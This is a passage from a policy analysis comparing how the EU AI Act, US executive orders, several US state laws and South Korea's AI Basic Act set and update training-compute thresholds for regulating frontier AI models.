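Article 97 lacks the urgency procedure that some EU laws have, which lets a delegated act apply immediately, subject to a later objection. The Commission therefore couldn't lower the threshold immediately after a breakthrough in efficiency. The delay gives developers some warning, but less than they need. Including the comment period, they would normally see a new threshold four to seven months before it applied, while planning and training a large model takes 5 to 18 months. The short notice hardly matters if the threshold rises, but if it falls, the Commission would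 have to write a later start date into the act to be fair to developers with training runs under way.

The delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use at least nine months before the end, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, although existing delegated acts would stay in force, but neither has a comparable means of making the Commission use the power.

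### Rebuttal and designation

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Training above the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers can know beforehand because developers allocate computing resources well in advance. A notification can therefore arrive while the model is still in training.

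With its notification, the provider can submit substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few successful rebuttals. If providers could make a good case for most models above the threshold, that would be evidence that the threshold was too low.

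The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its performance on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Recital 111 also mentions autonomy, scalability and the tools a model can use. The Commission may, but need not, update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, whereas Article 51(3) obliges it to act on the threshold. The procedure is the same for both.

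Designation requires no approval from Parliament or the Council, so it partly compensates for the missing urgency procedure. If somebody trained a dangerously capable model with 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could bring it under the systemic-risk duties without changing the threshold. But the Commission would first have to know about the model and gather evidence, and nobody has to notify it of a model just because the training compute is close to the threshold.

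A threshold that is too low is harder to correct case by case, because each provider has to argue separately for its own model's exclusion. A provider whose model the Commission designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 doesn't mention reassessment for models that are in scope because of the presumption, whose providers present their arguments with the original notification. A model that crossed 10^25 in 2024 may be far behind the frontier by 2027, and the Act's plainest remedy is for the Commission to raise the threshold.

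Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, wouldn't exempt every model below it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it would still have them under Article 51 if it performed as well as the most advanced models. In practice, the burden would shift from the provider, which has to explain why a model above the threshold should be exempt, to the Commission, which needs evidence from evaluations to show that a model below it has these capabilities.

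### The other number, which took 87 days

The Commission has already set one compute threshold without a delegated act. The AI Act puts lighter duties on all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. It defines these models by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no compute figure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

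The Commission started from another recital, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough. It then estimated how much compute is typically used to train such a model. By the 6ND formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a very large amount of text for a model of that size.

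The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 in a working paper, then raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. In a footnote, the Commission explains that it raised the figure because several of the reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, and it decided that these weren't representative of what the Act should cover. The public consultation opened on 22 April 2025 and closed a month later. The Commission presented a version to the AI Board, which represents the member states, on 30 June and published the final guidelines on 18 July. That was 87 days after the consultation opened, slightly less than the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act.

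The Commission could act quickly because the 10^23 figure has less legal force. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to pay attention to them. The figure is also only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, reserves the right to change its approach, and says it may take benchmarks into account later.

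The Commission can't change the 10^25 threshold through guidelines, because the legislators wrote that number into the Act. Guidelines can still affect which models reach it. An annex to the July guidelines covers what compute to count and how to estimate it, and a stricter or looser count can determine whether a model near the threshold reaches it.

The guidelines also contain a formula tied to 10^25. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the model is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the Article 51 threshold instead, currently about 3.3 × 10^24. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would raise this fallback to 3.3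 × 10^25 without any change to the guidelines.

Judging by the July exercise, the Commission could amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act in roughly six months, with three for preparation and three for scrutiny, or nine with an extension. Frontier compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 in six months and 3.3 in nine. The process is slow by the standards of AI development, but a threshold revised at that pace would never be far out of date.

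### What the Commission has done since 2025

In a government paper of 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers would begin to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported on the paper for MLex, a regulatory news service, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France also called in the paper for a pause in new legislation during the Commission's term. A delegated act would have fitted both requests, since it changes the threshold without reopening the Act.

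France's timetable was tight. The Commission would have had to adopt the act by about 2 May, fourteen weeks after the date of the paper, unless Parliament and the Council both waived their objections. The Commission spent the spring preparing the guidelines instead, and these did not change the 10^25 threshold.

By the end of July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who has warned of severe risks from advanced AI, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. The Act already had a rebuttal procedure, so they presumably wanted one that was clearer or easier to use. They did not necessarily want a higher threshold, and may have had a different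 number in mind from the two governments. The governments' interest in helping local firms is also relevant to the risk of capture.

The Commission intended to brief the member states on its plan to update the threshold at the AI Board meeting of 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider program of simplifying EU digital law. By then, the provider duties had applied for more than six weeks with the original threshold.

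In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the Act. Because the Omnibus was an ordinary law, it could have changed the 10^25 threshold directly, but the proposal left it unchanged. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

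LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing a note seen by MLex, reported in February that the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included work on a review of the compute threshold. An act on procedures for enforcing the general-purpose rules, including safeguards and fines, was at the top of the list. The criteria for systemic risk were among the lower-priority items, and it was unclear whether the Commission would adopt those in 2026.

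Being on the list did not guarantee an update. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August, so an act would have had to be ready within about three weeks of the article to complete the ordinary objection period before then.

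Parliament and the Council finished the Omnibus that summer, and it entered into force on 27 July. It doesn't amend Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. It rewrites three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add delegated powers on other subjects. The new text keeps the power over the threshold and its original term of five years from 1 August 2024, which also appears in the earlier wording preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation*. Eighteen months after France had asked the Commission to use the power, the legislators restated it without setting a deadline for its use.

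The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to legal force, which is within the six to nine months estimated for a delegated act, even though delegation is supposed to be faster. Most EU laws take far longer, but the Omnibus was unusually urgent because it was meant to postpone duties that would otherwise have applied in August. Its speed shows that the time saved by delegation depends on how much the institutions want a result.

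The National Law Review, a legal news site, points out that the Omnibus didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a repost of a Commission announcement, confirms that the AI Office can now enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. More than 20 months passed between the French paper and October 2026, long enough for frontier training compute to grow about fifteenfold if it grew fivefold a year.

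### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI counted 24 models above the threshold at the end of 2024 and more than 30 by June 2025. Its count is the best public one available, but there is no reliable official figure to compare it with. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 suggests that the total has probably at least doubled since the end of 2024.

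The number of models with legal duties will differ from any of these, partly because the Act counts some computation that outsiders rarely see. Some models that seem to fall just short of the threshold may therefore exceed it. The Commission is best placed to know, because providers must notify it. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection.

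With Grok 4, the largest known training run reached 50 times the threshold. If "state of the art" refers to the most advanced models, it is hard to describe the threshold as reflecting it. The reading based on a fixed level of capability is more favorable to the Commission, because the existence of larger models is then no reason to raise the threshold.

### Why the number hasn't moved

The Commission hasn't publicly given a conclusive reason for the delay. Four explanations are plausible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

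Workload is the best-supported explanation for the delay in changing the threshold. The Commission made enforcement procedures its top priority for 2026, and the Omnibus gave it several new tasks with deadlines. Besides the delegated acts due by August 2027, it must publish guidelines by the same month and guidance on monitoring products after sale by September 2027. The AI Office also gained new powers to supervise AI systems, and legislators added a clause requiring adequate resources for it. That these tasks delayed a change to the threshold is an inference, but a natural one, because officials with too much to do tend to start with the work that has deadlines. Workload explains the delay in 2026 better than the delay in 2025, when the Commission found time to set the 10^23 figure.

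There is partial evidence that no replacement has been agreed. The guidelines describe the search for better criteria as unfinished, although that passage concerns general-purpose models as a whole rather than systemic risk. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre set out several ways to update the threshold, each with drawbacks. But the Commission can change the number without a new measure. Its priority list included the threshold review but set the criteria aside, which suggests that it saw these as separate tasks. A disagreement about the threshold's purpose may be harder to resolve. Officials who want it to track the frontier would raise it to something like 10^26, while those who want it to track a fixed capability would keep or lower it. No source shows that the Commission is divided in this way.

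It is documented that the Commission wanted to keep the threshold out of its simplification program, but the idea that it feared seeming to deregulate is mostly inference. Critics were already calling the Omnibus deregulation, so the Commission may have worried that raising the threshold would look like a concession to industry. A more practical explanation is that putting the number into the Omnibus would have let Parliament and the governments bargain over it, while a delegated act leaves the choice with the Commission. Relaxing the rules for large models probably became harder to defend in 2026. In its August announcement that year, the Commission mentioned recent public concern about cybersecurity and about AI acting outside human control.

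Legal certainty is the weakest explanation. Bertuzzi, a journalist, presents the threshold as a test of how well adaptability fits with predictability, but the Commission is not known to have given this as a reason. A stable threshold does help developers plan, and a sudden reduction would impose duties on companies that hadn't expected them. But an increase would mostly remove duties, so legal certainty is a poor reason not to raise the threshold. The Commission's silence has also created uncertainty. Since July 2025, any company planning a training run of around 3 × 10^25 FLOP has known that the threshold might change, but not when or to what.

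The Commission's incentives may matter more than any of these, though this too is an inference. If it leaves the threshold low, it receives more notifications and some companies do unnecessary paperwork. If it raises the threshold and a model just below the new number causes serious harm, the public will know that the Commission exempted it. Article 51(3) doesn't offset this, because it sets no deadline for the Commission to either change the number or explain why it hasn't.

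## What did the US Commerce Department's updating power amount to?

The Commerce Department had the power to replace the American compute threshold for less than fifteen months and apparently never used it. President Biden granted the power in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the threshold for models was still the original 10^26 operations. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce more freedom to change the number than the European Commission has, but that power was much easier to abolish than the Commission's.

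### A number for the first day

Section 4.2 of the White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these mainly by their abilities, as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A company can't easily tell whether an untrained model will fit this description, so the order also needed measurable conditions.

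Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define "the set of technical conditions" that made a model or a computing cluster reportable, and then to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined the conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second if its machines shared one data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

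Under the default thresholds, a cluster at the limit needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable if it runs at full speed, and about a month at 40% of full speed. The cluster condition therefore covered anyone with the equipment to train a reportable model in roughly a month.

This design gave the United States a working threshold immediately and left an agency free to replace it. If Biden had only told the Secretary to choose a threshold, companies could have trained very large models without reporting them while officials settled on one. Because the Secretary could also change the order's initial figure of 10^26, corrections didn't need a president's signature.

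The Secretary didn't need the consent of the four officials, and no other institution had a set period in which to object, whereas Parliament and the Council have three months in the EU. The phrase "technical conditions" was also broad enough that the Secretary could probably have replaced the number with a formula, a benchmark score or a combination of measures. It is unclear whether the Commission could adopt a formula.

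Like the AI Act, though, the order set no date for an update. "As needed" leaves the timing to the Secretary's judgment, while "on a regular basis" suggests a schedule, but the order didn't specify one. A working default also removes much of the pressure to replace it. Biden could have made the default expire after, say, two years, but a slow agency would then have left the country with no threshold, which seems worse for a reporting duty than an old one.

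The order used 10^26 a second time, in a rule under which American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The Secretary had a separate power to revise the technical conditions for this reporting. The two thresholds were based on different statutes, and nothing in the order required them to stay equal.

### What one president orders, the next can revoke

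The legal basis for the model reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. The Act also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", for purposes that include studying what industry can provide. Earlier orders had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

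The words "or otherwise" let the Bureau start quickly, because it didn't have to write a regulation first. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

The connection to defense production was looser than usual. According to the Bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2024), most of its industry surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains and financial performance. The AI reports would also cover the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. The Bureau argued that makers of military equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable, safe and secure against theft. That argument is reasonable for questions about cybersecurity and reliability, but less convincing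 for the tests on biological weapons, which the Bureau justified by the need to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the models.

A more serious weakness was that Congress had never asked for a compute threshold. It had given the president a general power to collect information, which Biden chose to apply to AI. Trump reversed that choice on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. This ended both the default numbers and the duty to update them. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but 10^25 would remain in the law.

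### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, 317 days after the order, the Bureau proposed turning the survey into a permanent reporting system. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute would have quadrupled in that time. The proposal kept the model threshold but changed the definition of a cluster.

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
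| Training compute, models in general | Over 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training compute, biological-sequence models | Over 10^23 operations | The same, in a separate survey |
| Network speed of a cluster | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |

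Requiring a faster network narrows the definition of a cluster, while dropping the single-location requirement widens it. Under that requirement, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighboring buildings. But the text still refers to "data center networking", so it isn't clear how far apart the machines could be.

The last change can alter the size of a reportable cluster by a factor of two. Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this makes possible. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips without sparsity, but only 160,000 at the advertised speed with it. The Bureau also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, the convention behind the 6ND formula.

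Biden's order counted the computation used to train a model, while the Bureau proposed to count the computation in a "training run". It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later training might have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. But the definition can also mean the whole process, which would put the model above the threshold.

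Companies above a threshold would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October, and include anything they planned for the following six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

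The order referred to updates on a regular basis, but the Bureau promised only to change the conditions "as necessary and appropriate". It seems to have expected the thresholds to rise, because it wrote that updates might limit how many more companies came into scope as the technology spread. It invited comments on the thresholds, but its specific questions were about the numbers, not how often or by what method to revise them.

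The reports would have been good evidence for raising the threshold but much less useful for lowering it. The Bureau would have known about the largest training runs up to six months before they began, including runs that developers never made public. But a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations had nothing to report, so the Bureau would have had to look elsewhere for signs that models of that size were becoming dangerous. It could have surveyed those companies, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect them.

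The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024, lists it as not finalized, and no final version is known from the two months between then and the order's revocation. No other amendment is known either, so the default threshold of 10^26 seems to have applied for as long as the order was in force.

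This is weak evidence that the Department neglected its duty. No developer had officially reported a model above the threshold by mid-2024, so a regulator who wanted to catch the next generation of models had little reason to raise it yet. The order had already been revoked when Grok 4 far exceeded the threshold.

### Why an American agency needs months to change a number

A president can change a number in an executive order with a signature. To bind companies by regulation, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone respond, considers the responses and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The rule usually takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. The White House also reviews drafts of rules it considers significant before publication, often for up to 90 days at each stage. It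 considered the Bureau's proposal significant.

The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the general procedure but still requires at least 30 days for comments, except for temporary rules in urgent circumstances. The Bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024, exactly 30 days after publication, which left 101 days until the change of president. The required comment period was therefore a small part of the delay, and most of the time went into drafting before publication.

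The proposal would also have made later updates slower. It wrote 10^26 into the regulation, so each new number would have required another proposal and comment period. The Bureau could have avoided this by having the regulation refer to a threshold that it published separately and revised on a fixed schedule. Opponents could still have commented on the method once and then on its results, though they might have objected that this was a way around public comment.

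Agencies can skip notice and comment for good cause, when the delay would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, although courts read this exception narrowly. A sudden jump in the abilities of small models might count as good cause for lowering a threshold, but ordinary growth in training compute probably wouldn't, because an agency can see it coming. The procedure also doesn't apply to guidance that only explains existing law, or to military and foreign affairs. Export controls are exempt too, which is how the same Bureau could issue the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 without a prior comment period, while its reporting rule remained a draft.

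A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order. Its authority came partly from the Defense Production Act itself, so the new administration would probably have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it. However, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the previous one by simple majority, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Congress could have canceled a rule finalized in late 2024 this way. Officials could also have declined to enforce the rule without repealing it.

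Agency rules also face a greater risk of being struck down in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves. This shouldn't matter much if Congress expressly lets an agency set and revise a compute threshold, because the Court accepted that Congress can delegate such choices. The agency would still have to stay within the limits of its authority and give good reasons for the new number.

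It matters more when an agency bases a threshold on an older, general statute. A company that challenged the reporting rule could have asked a court to decide independently whether the Defense Production Act covers tests for dangerous AI abilities. In another 2024 case, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, the Court held that the six-year limit for such challenges starts when a rule injures the company that sues. A start-up could therefore challenge a threshold that older companies had accepted for a decade. An agency that expects lawsuits will probably spend longer on its justification, and each yearly update would give opponents a new decision to challenge.

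### Executive Order 14409 and the classified threshold

For over sixteen months after the revocation, no presidential order provided a replacement. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a category of "covered frontier models". It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model belongs in the category. The order gives no compute figure and doesn't mention training compute. The agencies may use compute to decide which models to test, but outsiders can't tell.

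The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, makes the decision. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director decides only where the threshold lies or also whether each model meets it. In practice the difference may be small, since companies can't apply a classified test themselves. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department, which includes that institute, previously set the threshold and is now one of several bodies consulted.

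The rest of the system is voluntary on paper. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order itself doesn't define "covered frontier model". It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials make the criteria too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

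Two days after the 1 August deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished the framework on time, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

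Whether companies can decline in practice is disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its view has some support. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a request for early access, whatever the order provides.

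The government took several other steps in the autumn, but none published a threshold for covered models. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of the same day asked for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. The definition might eventually affect which systems federal rules cover, but it is separate from the classified threshold. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which NIST tied to the AI Action Plan of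 July 2025, not to Executive Order 14409.

By November, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, the government's public source of test results, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over the center's findings, while others thought a closer connection to the president might bring it more money and attention. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

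### A published number or an official's decision

In 2024, a developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations could calculate for itself that it would have to report. Under the 2026 order, it has to ask the government, which may not know the answer until the model is far enough along to test. By then the developer has spent most of the money. If participation is truly voluntary, this uncertainty matters little, because a developer can ignore the designation. But if refusing could lead to a suspended release, the designation matters much more to the developer's plans than the reporting requirement did, and the developer has less information in advance about whether it will apply.

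Officials can change a classified threshold much faster than a regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that they could widen or narrow the scope of their review without public notice or consultation. This flexibility would help if a new technique suddenly made small models good at hacking, but a company could lose several months if the test changed while it was preparing a release.

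A cyber test can also identify a small model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and exclude a huge one that is not. Keeping the test itself secret is sensible because developers could train their models on published questions, and some questions might reveal weaknesses in real systems. Those reasons apply less to the general criteria or to the number of models that officials have designated. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two companies with similar models the same way.

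Case-by-case decisions can be more transparent than this. The European Commission also designates individual models, but it publishes its criteria and a list of the models it designates. The US government could similarly publish a compute threshold above which developers would submit a model, while keeping the questions in its cyber tests classified. Officials would still have to update the threshold, but a mistake in it would matter less because what happened to the model would depend on the test results.

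## How do American states, the US Congress and South Korea divide the task?

Three states wrote the old federal figure of 10^26 operations into their laws while the federal government moved to a classified test. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three states, only a new law can change the number. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its president can change it by decree.

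The table compares these laws with two bills that divide the work differently: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress a year later. All six laws and bills start from a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Law or bill | Who proposes a change | Who decides | How often | By what standard |
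|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Legislature and governor, by a new law | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | The definition should cover models "at the frontier" |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, by regulation | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Models that pose a significant risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature and governor, by a new law | Yearly report from 2028, with updates "if any" | None |
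| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency, consulting the Attorney General | Legislature and governor, by a new law | Yearly report from 2029, with updates "if any" | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy, by a rule | Congress, by a joint resolution | No schedule | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | President, by decree | No schedule | None in the Act |

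### California's yearly recommendation

California's SB 53 has the most detailed update clause of the three state laws. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to change the definition of a frontier model, so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The threshold should therefore rise when the frontier does, even if better methods are making smaller models more dangerous. The EU's AI Act leaves open whether its own threshold should do the same.

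The department must consider five things. The first is similar thresholds elsewhere, and it must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purpose. The second is comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and government. The other three are whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is a simple test that developers can apply before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because developers rarely publish their figures.

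The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of 7 August 2026. The California Department of Technology has gathered evidence, however. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it invited anyone to submit comments before 1 June 2026 but asked them to leave out confidential information because it may publish the responses. Developers therefore couldn't use the form to tell the state privately how much compute their next models would need, which is information the department needs.

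The first report could reasonably recommend no change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26, few enough to be fairly called the frontier. It also cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Two hundred would be too many to fit that description, so the department will probably have to recommend an increase before the end of the decade.

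Suppose the department recommends a new threshold in its first report. Legislators would introduce a bill by February 2027 and pass it by mid-September, and the governor would have until October to sign it. As an ordinary California law, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report and 19 months after the public comments closed. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute would have increased about thirteenfold in those 19 months. An urgency bill can take effect on signature, but it needs two-thirds of each house. The department could avoid much of the problem by recommending a number that suits 2028, or a schedule of increases for several years. The phrase "whether and how" seems broad enough to allow either.

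### How the Attorney General lost the power to update

California twice came close to letting an agency adjust the threshold. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. He did not object to the clause on annual updates.

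SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, originally gave the Attorney General a similar power. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that would have let the Attorney General change the threshold from 2027. Legislators removed that power in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for its final hearing on the bill, lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue test for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

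The power to update was thus one item in a larger bargain. The analysis doesn't show which opponents asked for its removal or how much they cared about it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the bill outright, and the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. The trade may well have been worthwhile, since SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't. But it left the department with no power except persuasion. An article in Lawfare mistakenly says the department can update the definition. The legislature has to adopt any update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

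### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. She signed the amendments, which brought the law into line with California's, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

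New York's update clause requires less than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year from 2028 and include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office can comply without considering the threshold. It can also make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. Its rules could clarify how developers should count their operations, but they can't replace a number that the legislature wrote into the statute. The office therefore has more freedom to change what companies report than to change which companies must report.

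Illinois has a nearly identical clause, except that the first report is due in January 2029, according to the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). By the time of the first report, the law will have been in force for two years, during which frontier compute would grow by a factor of 25. A more specific clause in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions, but the Senate sent that bill back to committee in May.

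The three states have the same threshold only because they copied it. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still have similar duties in New York and Illinois. Lowering the threshold in one state would have a much wider effect, because Crowell & Moring read these laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A company that operates nationally therefore has duties once its model passes the lowest of the three thresholds.

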